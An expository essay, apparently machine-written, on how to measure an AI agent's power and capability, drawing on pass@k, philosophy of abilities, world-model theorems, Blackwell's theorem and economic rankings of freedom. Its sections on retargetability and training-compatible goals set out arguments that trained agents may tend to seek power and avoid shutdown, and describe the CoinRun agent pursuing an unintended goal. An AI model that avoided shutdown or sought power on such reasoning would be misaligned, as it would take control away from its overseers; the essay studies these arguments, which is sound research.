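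The same problem arises in the data when agents get more rounds. On questions with two independent searches, the base agent's success in a single run fell from 32% with two rounds to 19% with five. Zhai and colleagues offer a proof that allowing more rounds can never reduce success, because an agent can leave the extra rounds unused. The proof holds for what an agent could do, but the base agent behaved differently when it was allowed more rounds.

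One remedy is to require a minimum success rate. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with most of the weight on low values. At 64 attempts, half the weight falls on required success rates below about 1.1%. The ranking of two models on pass@k can therefore reverse when the required success rate is 90%, much as the ranking of the precise and noisy agents reversed when the threshold for reaching an outcome rose.

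Research on prompting draws the same distinction. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) holds that a well-trained model can produce any meaningful sentence with nonzero probability, but calls a model controllable only if, for each such sentence, some starting text makes the model almost certain to produce it.

Repeated attempts can make an unreliable model reliable at a task if successes can be detected and failures do no harm. A model that solves a programming problem 5% of the time will solve it within 64 attempts 96% of the time, and a program that runs the tests can identify the working answer. The model combined with the test program and permission to retry is therefore a more capable agent than the model alone. Retrying doesn't help in the same way when the first mistake may be permanent, as with a bank transfer or a deleted database.

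## What an agent with a fixed goal could do

Suppose training has given the precise agent a single goal, B, which it always pursues. It then follows one policy. If its capability set contains only what it will actually do, the set has one member, (0, 1, 0), so its empowerment is zero and its POWER under uniform rewards is 0.5. It reliably produces B, yet it gets the same scores as an agent with no influence.

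The measures avoid this result by assuming that the agent could have acted otherwise. Fox's definition, for example, lets the agent choose any policy available to it. That assumption needs justification when the agent is a machine with one goal.

### What it takes to be able

Philosophers have long debated a similar question about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) starts with the conditional analysis, which has roots in David Hume and holds that a person is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. This analysis supports the usual description of the precise agent, which would bring about A if it tried.

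Keith Lehrer objected by describing a person who is offered a bowl of sweets but has a pathological aversion to the red ones. If this person chose a red sweet, they would take one. But they can't choose one, so they seem unable to take one. A machine built to pursue B may be in the same position with A. Its motors would carry out a plan to reach A if it had one, but nothing inside it can produce such a plan.

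The conditional analysis can also deny abilities that people have. When a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, it is false that she would have holed it if she had tried, yet she seems able to hole such putts. The noisy agent fails like this one time in five. Romy Jaster's account requires success in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which the person intends to act. Whether the noisy agent can bring about C then depends on whether 80% is high enough. A machine that never intends A has no such proportion unless the relevant situations include some in which it has a different goal.

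Other philosophers treat abilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if struck. Michael Fara holds that a person is able to do something if they are disposed to do it when they try. By this standard, a robot can open a valve even if a supervisor would cut its power whenever it reached for the handle. Randolph Clarke objects that if something would stop a person and they have no say in that, it is not up to them whether they exercise the capacity. Vetter and Jaster argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017) that such accounts share some of the conditional analysis's problems.

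Consistent with Clarke's view, the robot's capability set excludes opening the valve, because the supervisor is part of the environment and no policy gets the valve open. A capability set describes what philosophers call a specific ability, such as the one a tennis player has when she stands at the service line with a racquet and ball. When she is miles from any court, she has only her general ability to serve. Describing what a robot can do in general therefore requires a capability set for each of a range of environments.

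The broader modal analysis holds that someone is able to do something if they do it in some possible world that meets a certain condition, so the answer depends on which condition we choose. If we hold fixed the entire past and the laws of nature, a deterministic program can do only what it does, which gives the set with one member. If we hold fixed only its hardware and surroundings, it can do much more. In some versions the condition varies with the speaker's interests. For example, someone whose bicycle has been stolen can still ride if the speaker is asking about skill, but not if the speaker is asking whether they can ride now.

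A central dispute about free will is whether it is legitimate to relax the condition. As *Are Abilities Dispositions?* explains, some philosophers hold that the ability to act otherwise is just a matter of what we would have done had things been different, and others reject this. To measure a machine's power, we have to state what stays fixed and what may vary, but we don't have to settle this dispute, which is largely about responsibility.

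### Four readings of "could"

For an artificial agent, there are at least four candidates for the policies it could follow:

1. every policy that its body and environment permit
2. every policy that it could work out with its own information and computing power
3. every policy that it would follow if someone gave it another goal
4. every policy that it would have after retraining

These can give very different sets. Suppose the noisy agent chooses its target by pressing one of three buttons, and training has given it the single goal A. It knows which button aims at A, but a coin toss decided which of the other two aims at B and which at C. The agent doesn't know the result and cannot receive a new goal.

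| What may vary | Environment dynamics in the set | Highest chance of C |
|---|---|---|
| The button, regardless of what the agent knows | the noisy agent's whole triangle | 0.8 |
| The policy, given what the agent knows | the segment from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 |
| The goal it receives | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) only | 0.1 |
| Its training | the whole triangle, if training reveals the wiring | 0.8 |

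In the second row, pressing either unfamiliar button gives B and C equal chances of 0.45, because the coin toss was fair. The triangle has shrunk to a line, and the agent's empowerment has fallen from 0.66 bits to 0.40. (Objective and subjective empowerment differ in the same way.)

The philosopher Anthony Kenny described a similar case. Someone drawing from a face-down pack can pick a card that is either red or black on request, but can't pick specifically a red card or specifically a black card on request. The noisy agent can get "B or C" with probability 0.9, but can't get either one with a probability above 0.45. Kenny also pointed out that hitting the bullseye once doesn't mean a hopeless darts player has the ability to hit it. Pass@k can mislead for the same reason.

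Experimenting lets the agent recover much of what it has lost. If it may press one unfamiliar button for practice, it can press the same button again after seeing C and switch to the other after seeing B. This raises its chance of getting C on the next press from 0.45 to 0.695. The second reading therefore depends on whether the agent has time to learn and whether its mistakes while learning count.

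### Agents that take a goal as an input

The third reading is clearest for agents built to accept instructions. Such an agent has a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. Because the goal is an input to the policy, changing it leaves the agent the same. The agent's capability set then contains the environment dynamics that result from each goal, along with any mixtures of them it can produce.

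This set can still be much smaller than the set the agent's body permits. The agent may pursue some goals badly and refuse others. A language model trained to refuse a request resembles Lehrer's person with the sweets, except that its developers could retrain it to comply.

Competence at many goals can also reveal what the environment permits. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a sufficiently competent goal-conditioned policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities approximately. Their theorem has these conditions:

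- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities do not change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent observes the state fully and chooses its actions without randomness.
- For every goal with up to *n* successive subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

If *P* is the true probability of a transition, the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

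√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

In a variant of the stiff door example, the robot closes the door after each success so that it can repeat the test. A push opens the door with probability 0.9. If δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.045 for goals with 101 subgoals and 0.014 for goals with 1,001.

In the proof, the agent has to bet on how many of ten pushes will succeed. A tester gives it a goal that it can meet either by starting with action L and then having at most *k* pushes succeed, or by starting with action R and then having more than *k* succeed. Suppose each push succeeds with probability 0.9. When *k* is 8, more than eight successes has probability 0.74, so R is the better first action. When *k* is 9, at most nine successes has probability 0.65, so L is better. An optimal agent switches from R to L between these two values only if the chance of success on each push is between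 about 0.84 and 0.93. Using more pushes narrows this range.

For goals that concern only the next step, however, Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all of them whatever the value of a given transition probability, so nothing about that probability can be inferred from its choices.

Experiments also tested a simplified method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

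The theorem connects the third reading to the first. A tester can estimate the transition probabilities by watching what an agent does with many goals, and then calculate what every other policy would bring about. But small errors in the estimates compound over repeated steps. The robot's chance of opening the door on 20 pushes in a row is about 12%, while an estimate of 0.855 for each push would give only 4%. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent could find those other policies itself. Richens and colleagues note that it proves the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

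### How far the theorem extends

Several papers from 2026 relax these conditions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over a set of test goals and allows the agent to act at random. When the agent can't see the full state, simple bets show only which outcome is more likely, because an agent makes the same bet whether an event's probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi therefore offers the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and raises those odds until the agent prefers the lottery. The odds at which it switches give the event's probability.

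*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also covers agents that randomise or see only part of the state, provided δ is below one half. The goals still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. In the proof, moving at random after the first choice is an optimal way to carry out the goal, because the agent isn't penalised for taking a long time. The theorem therefore shows that the agent has information about the probabilities, but not that it can move around efficiently.

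An agent may also have to discover which of several environments it is in. If reaching a goal requires turning left at a junction in one building and right at an identical junction in another, an agent that does well in both must reach the junction with a different memory in each. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove this in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, assuming that near-optimal agents are likely enough to pass through the junction. This does not imply that the memory contains a full model of either building. Reconstructing the local dynamics from the memory requires the further assumption that it can predict how well each action would serve a range of extra test goals.

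The fewer goals an agent can achieve, the less its competence implies about what it knows. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) show in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that agents that can achieve a limited set of intended results must have a partial model of the world. They distinguish what a robot's body allows across many tasks, such as picking up an unobstructed red block, from what its current task requires, such as stacking that block on a blue one. A robot's skill at stacking is evidence about the transitions involved in stacking, but may give little evidence about what else its arm could do.

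An imperfect agent's competence also has a limit. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if a deterministic agent looks only at the current state and is not optimal, no bound below 1 on its failure rate holds for goals of every depth. Small shortfalls multiply across subgoals, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible at one subgoal may do less than 1% as well as possible at 500 in a row. So although the error in Richens and colleagues' theorem approaches zero as goals get deeper, no such agent can meet the theorem's condition at every depth.

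Lu and colleagues instead test knowledge of one transition at a time. If the agent never falls short on the relevant goals, a depth of 10 limits the error to about 0.045, compared with 0.14 for the door under the earlier bound. But their test takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can only check an agent's knowledge of dynamics that the tester already knows.

### What retraining could produce

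An agent that can't accept a new goal may still acquire one through training. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) studies decision procedures with adjustable settings, such as the reward function used in training. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging its settings can redirect its choice from the first set to the second. The paper uses "retargetable" to describe the training process and "power-seeking" to describe the agent it produces.

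"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" extends the counting argument behind POWER's theorem to procedures that need not be optimal, and makes it more precise. If each setting that leads to one set of outcomes has *n* distinct counterparts that lead to the other, at least *n* times as many settings favour the second set. For example, if Pac-Man can either die or survive to eat a cherry or an apple, *n* is 2 for an agent that picks the most valuable outcome. A "stubborn" procedure that chooses death whatever its settings has no such counterparts, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

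How far retraining can redirect an agent depends on the training algorithm. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts in a room with a key and can find a sword elsewhere. An algorithm that explores far enough will train an agent to take the key if keys are worth more than swords, and to leave for the sword if swords are worth more. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never finds a way out of the first room, so it can't train an agent to leave, whatever the items are worth. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much more widely, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be more retargetable.

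The fourth reading therefore describes the developer and the training algorithm as much as the agent. It also needs a limit on the amount of retraining, because enough retraining may leave a network with little in common with the original agent. Retargetability in Turner and Tadepalli's sense does not guarantee control, because a procedure that ignores its settings and picks an outcome at random can also qualify if it already favours the larger set of outcomes.

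### Goals compatible with training

Training can also leave an observer unsure which goal an agent has. In the game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour in training was equally consistent with the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

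The next question is what such an agent would do in a new situation where it can shut down. Suppose shutting down gives a reward of 10 once, and another state gives 4 on every visit. If the agent discounts the future heavily, shutting down may be best. Swapping the two values makes the other state give 10 on every visit, so the agent should stay active. The swap doesn't change the rewards in training, so the new reward function is also compatible with training. If *n* states allow this swap, at least *n* times as many compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutting down. With three such states, at least three quarters of the compatible goals that favour either option favour avoiding shutdown.

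To turn this proportion into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to pick any compatible goal. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that no reward is negative, that the agent gives enough weight to the future, and that it can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. They call for research on how likely these assumptions are to hold. The first assumption is especially doubtful because, as Thorstad argued about shuffled values, training may favour some goals over others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues more broadly that theorems with substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals.

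The training-compatible set also differs from the four readings of "could" because it lists what an agent might want, given what an observer has seen. A new observation can shorten this list without affecting the agent's abilities. For example, moving the coin showed which way the CoinRun agent would run but didn't change where it was able to go.

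## Ranking agents that want different things

Suppose the precise agent wants A and the noisy agent wants C. The precise agent succeeds with probability 1 and the noisy agent with probability 0.8, but the precise agent may have the easier goal. Scores on more general utility functions are even harder to compare, because rescaling an agent's utilities changes its optimal value but not what it wants or can do.

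A better test is whether each agent would gain by swapping capability sets with the other while keeping its own goal. Here neither would, because the precise agent's chance of A would fall from 1 to 0.8 and the noisy agent's chance of C would fall from 0.8 to 0.

### When the goals don't matter

The noisy agent would gain by exchanging sets with its steadier version, which hits its target with probability 0.9 and can do everything the noisy agent can. For example, the steadier agent can imitate the noisy agent aiming at C by choosing its target at random, with probability 15/17 for C and 1/17 each for A and B. The noisy agent therefore loses nothing in the exchange, whatever it wants, so we can rank the two without knowing their goals.

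*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* distinguishes this case from the weaker one in which one set merely includes another. In the weaker case, the agent with the larger set never does worse but may do no better. For instance, if the noisy agent gains the option (0.5, 0.5, 0) but wants only A, its best chance is still 0.8. The steadier agent's set extends beyond the noisy agent's in every direction, so it has the higher optimal value for every goal except complete indifference. An agent should accept some risk for such an improvement. If the noisy agent wants only C, becoming steadier is worth up to a one-in-nine risk of losing all chance of C.

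Statisticians compare sources of information in a similar way. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) considers an experiment whose results have probabilities that depend on the state of the world. A decision problem lists the available actions and the loss from each action in each state. Any rule for choosing an action from the result has an expected loss in each state. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, rules based on its results can achieve every combination of expected losses that rules based on the other's results can.

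The theorem links this relation to a second one, sufficiency. One experiment is sufficient for another if we can reproduce the second's results by adding noise to the first's, without knowing the true state. Suppose one test of a machine is right 90% of the time and another 80%, whether or not the machine is faulty. Randomly reversing one in eight of the first test's results lowers its accuracy to 80%, so the first test is sufficient for the second.

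In 1951 Blackwell proved that if one experiment is sufficient for another, it is also more informative, but he proved the converse only for two states. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with proving the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and gives a new proof without that restriction. So if everyone would do at least as well with one experiment as with another, whatever their losses, the second must be equivalent to a noisy version of the first.

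Many experiments can't be ranked this way. A test that never raises a false alarm but misses half of all faults is better than the 80% test if stopping a sound machine would be ruinous, but worse if a machine is as likely to be faulty as sound and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

Inclusion compares agents by what they can bring about. Blackwell's theorem, which concerns what a decision-maker can learn, is related to this comparison when agents differ only in their sensors. An agent with the more informative sensor can add noise to its readings to reproduce the other agent's, and then do whatever that agent would do, so its capability set includes the other's.

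### Language models on a budget

In *LLM Capability Limits*, Liu (2026) proves a similar result for language-model systems with a limited budget of tokens, time or energy. Liu considers all the decision rules a system can carry out within the budget, where a rule gives the probability of each answer to each input. One system does at least as well as another on every task with bounded losses if and only if its set of rules includes the other's, after all mixtures and limits are added to both sets. If it does not, the other system does better under some way of scoring answers. This is true however common or rare each possible input is.

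The ranking can depend on the budget. Suppose the right answer is 1 if two random bits differ and 0 if they match. An older system sees only the first bit and always answers 0, so it is right half the time. A newer system sees both bits. It is always right with a large budget, but with a small one it can only give the wrong answer. The upgrade has expanded what the system can do with a large budget but made it worse with a small one.

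Liu also tested a language model on 64 tasks at two levels of reasoning effort. The table shows how many tasks it completed correctly.

| Token limit | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 35 | 48 |
| 2,048 | 62 | 52 |
| 4,096 | 63 | 62 |
| 8,192 | 63 | 64 |

Every high-effort failure was an answer cut off by the token limit. At 2,048 tokens, 11 tasks were solved only with low effort and one only with high effort, so neither set of solved tasks contained the other. The difference in each of the last two rows is a single task, but the first two rows are good evidence that the ranking reversed on these tasks.

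Testing for inclusion directly would take very many tasks. Liu gives a lower bound on the number of tests needed to recover a set of decision rules to a given accuracy. For just ten yes-or-no questions, each halving of the permitted error multiplies this bound by about 23.

### When neither set includes the other

Inclusion does not rank most pairs of agents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* accepts that real options will rarely, if ever, be related by inclusion, because most choices give up some possibilities to gain others. A numerical measure ranks every pair, but the order of the precise and noisy agents depends on the measure.

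| Measure | Precise agent | Noisy agent | Steadier agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area, as a share of the large triangle | 0% | 49% | 72% |
| Outcomes it can reach with probability 0.8 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Outcomes it can reach with probability 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 1 | 0.66 | 1.02 |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 0.667 | 0.675 | 0.713 |
| POWER, reward of 1 for A or B with equal chance | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
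| Individual power in bits, exponent 1.5 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.36 |
| Individual power in bits, exponent 2 | 1 | 0.94 | 1.28 |

The precise agent scores higher than the noisy agent in four rows and lower in the other four. This tally means little, since we could add rows that favour either agent. The steadier agent scores at least as high as the noisy agent in every row. It beats the precise agent in seven of the eight rows, but it cannot bring about all the dynamics that the precise agent can, because it can neither guarantee A nor rule out C.

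Most of these measures never fall when an agent gains options, because it can ignore the new ones. Area, empowerment and the number of outcomes within reach may stay the same, but POWER must rise if the agent gains dynamics it could not bring about before and the distribution gives every region of reward functions some probability. This is because the new dynamics are better than anything the agent could do before under some reward function and all those close enough to it.

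Individual power can fall when options are added, because it uses a fixed model of how people behave. In Heitzig and Potham's model of human error, a person has less power with 100 options than with 19. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010), a survey of how economists rank sets of options, gives more extreme examples. If chance picks from the set, adding a below-average option lowers the expected result. If a mortal enemy picks, adding an option worse than all the others makes the result worse.

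### Letting the goals vote

Instead of averaging scores, we could count the goals for which each agent has the higher optimal value. Under uniform rewards, the precise agent does better for about 70% of goals, although its POWER is lower. It does better for at least two thirds of goals under any distribution that treats the three outcomes alike and excludes goals that value all three equally. This is because C is the only best outcome for at most a third of goals, and the precise agent does better for all the others.

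This method doesn't rank every pair either. Imagine an avoiding agent that can rule out any one outcome but must leave the other two to a fair coin toss. Compare it with the noisy agent on a goal that gives the best outcome a utility of 1, the worst 0 and the middle one *m*. The optimal values are:

- noisy agent: 0.8 + 0.1*m*
- avoiding agent: 0.5 + 0.5*m*

The avoiding agent does better only if *m* is above 0.75. The noisy agent wins the vote if most goals have one good outcome and two bad ones, and the avoiding agent wins if most have two good outcomes and one bad one. Both distributions can be symmetric across A, B and C, so not knowing which outcome an agent prefers is not enough to determine the ranking. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves more generally that no ranking that agrees with the vote under every such distribution can rank all pairs.

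The paper also considers a looser form of inclusion that allows outcomes to be relabelled. An agent that can guarantee A or B then has as much power as one that can guarantee B or C. Thorstad describes a similar comparison of states by Turner and colleagues. However, a larger set in this sense may not win more votes. Suppose one action gives A, B and C the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while another lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels A and B turns the first action's result into one of the second action's options, so the second action gives more power by this definition. But the first is better whenever A is worth more than B, which is as likely as the reverse.

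### Splitting an outcome

All these comparisons depend on what counts as a separate outcome. Suppose C comes in two equally likely versions, and neither agent can influence which one occurs. Splitting C this way doesn't change what the agents can do. But if each version has its own independent uniform reward, the value of aiming at C is the average of two draws, which is very high less often than a single draw. The noisy agent's POWER falls from 0.675 to 0.660, below the precise agent's 0.667.

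Splitting A in the same way has the opposite effect:

| Outcomes with their own uniform rewards | Precise agent | Noisy agent |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| A, B, two versions of C | 0.667 | 0.660 |
| two versions of A, B, C | 0.646 | 0.660 |

Someone could therefore make a particular agent score higher by choosing which outcome to describe in more detail. Empowerment is the same in all three rows, because learning which version occurred gives no further information about what the agent did. Area fares worse than POWER, because its natural replacement with four outcomes is volume, and both agents' sets have zero volume. The sets are flat because the two versions of the split outcome always have equal probability.

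These splits don't affect inclusion either, but inclusion can fail if a new distinction matters to what an agent can control. Suppose the steadier agent always gets the first version of C, while the noisy agent can aim at either version. The steadier agent's set still includes the noisy agent's if we ignore the versions, but not if we distinguish them, because only the noisy agent can bring about the second version.

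If one agent includes another, it still does after some outcomes are merged, because an agent that can match another in full detail can also match it in less detail. Neither the precise agent nor the noisy one includes the other, so no finer description of the outcomes could change that. A finding that one agent does include another is less secure, because a finer description might overturn it.

### Counting options

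Economists have faced the same problem in comparing how much freedom different sets of options give a person. Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. The standard approach gives the same value to a set with only that career and a set that also includes many others. One reason to value the extra options is that Jill's preferences might change. David Kreps developed this idea in 1979 in a model where people value flexibility because they are unsure what they will want later.

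Another approach ignores preferences altogether. In 1990, Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

1. All sets with only one option give equal freedom.
2. Having two options gives more freedom than having only one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing one from both, does not change how they rank.

The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms is by number of options. The first and third axioms imply that we can replace the options in a set one at a time without changing how much freedom it gives, so sets of the same size give the same freedom. The second and third imply that each extra option adds freedom. Pattanaik and Xu call this principle of counting options "naive".

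Foster traces the result mainly to the first axiom. Suppose we weaken the second so that an extra option may add nothing, and the third so that it covers adding options but not removing them. The only rankings left count options up to some limit and ignore the rest, so a limit of one makes all sets equal.

Counting options also ignores Sen's point that they differ in worth. In an example Foster adapts from Sen, one set contains a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, and the other a bad, an awful and a dismal one. Counting ranks the two sets equally, even if everyone would prefer any option in the first to any in the second.

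Counting also fails when agents can randomise, because the precise and noisy agents can each bring about infinitely many distributions, so their counts are equal. Counting only the corners of each set gives two for the precise agent and three for the noisy agent, but this number can fall when a set grows. If the noisy agent gained the option (0.5, 0.5, 0), its set would have four corners, but if it could bring about every distribution, its set would have only three.

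Other economists have measured variety instead. Foster mentions Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert's argument that the differences between options matter, rather than their number. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe developed a theory of diversity in which each attribute has a weight and counts once if any option in the set has it. Adding two nearly identical versions of C would then increase diversity little more than adding one. But someone has to choose the attributes and their weights, and the ranking can depend on that choice.

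### Between inclusion and an average

A ranking of option sets can allow for several possible preferences, instead of ignoring preferences or assuming a single one. One set gives at least as much "effective freedom" as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might have. If only one preference is possible, this ranking compares the best option in each set, and if every preference is possible, one set ranks at least as high as another only when it contains all of the other's options. Foster's survey shows that the more the possible preferences agree, the more pairs of sets can be ranked.

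The same method can rank the precise and noisy agents. If we rule out goals for which C is better than both A and B, the precise agent does at least as well as the noisy one for every remaining goal. We don't need to know how much better A or B is, or how likely any goal is.

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1995 that the concept of freedom needs a ranking of all sets to be of practical use. He gave each possible preference a utility function and a probability, then scored each set by averaging the utility of its best option under each preference. This is the same calculation as average optimal value, with a person's possible preferences in place of an agent's possible rewards. It has the same weakness, which is that changing the probabilities or the utilities can change the ranking. Foster points out that one set has at least as much effective freedom as another exactly when it scores at least as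 high under every choice of probabilities.

Even counting options is a special case of Arrow's average. Suppose every order of preference is equally likely, and an option's utility is the number of options it beats or ties with, including itself. With three options, a set of one scores 2 on average, a set of two scores 2.67 and the full set scores 3, whichever options they contain. So counting can also amount to a rather peculiar weighting of preferences.

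These averages assume that people learn their preferences before choosing. Foster imagines Kamala, who likes dance scenes on some nights and fight scenes on others. One film is excellent for the first mood and terrible for the second, another is the reverse, and a third is tolerable for both. The third adds nothing to the first two if she knows her mood before choosing, but it may be the sensible choice if she doesn't. POWER similarly assumes that an agent knows its reward before acting. If an agent had to act before learning which of three independent uniform rewards applied, anything it did would score 0.5 on average, so the precise and noisy agents would tie.

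### Power relative to a frame

Some researchers hold that any such measurement depends on a point of view. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether something is an agent depends on four choices, which together form a reference frame:

- where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings
- which causal variables to use in deciding whether the system is the source of its own actions
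- what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal
- which changes in behaviour count as adapting

A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees, for example, could be described as having that goal. To call this description meaningless, we need a principle for telling real goals from trivial ones. Abel and colleagues give a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention usefulness for prediction or explanation as one possible standard.

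Their claim is about whether a system has agency, but the choice of boundary also affects how much power it has. They repeat Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Suppose a short person with a long stick can press a button that a taller person without one can't reach. The short person can reach higher if we count the stick as part of that person, but the taller one can if we count it as part of the surroundings and compare the two in the same room with no stick.

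This view is compatible with ranking by inclusion or by a stated weighting, because both require a frame. It also does not make every ranking arbitrary. Once we fix the boundary, the period, the outcomes and the policies open to each agent, whether one capability set includes another is a matter of fact. The steadier agent can do everything the noisy agent can, whatever weights we choose. But a shared frame does not settle whether the precise agent or the noisy agent has more power. Two people can agree on everything either agent could do and still rank them differently, because one cares more about reaching C and the other about being able to prevent it.
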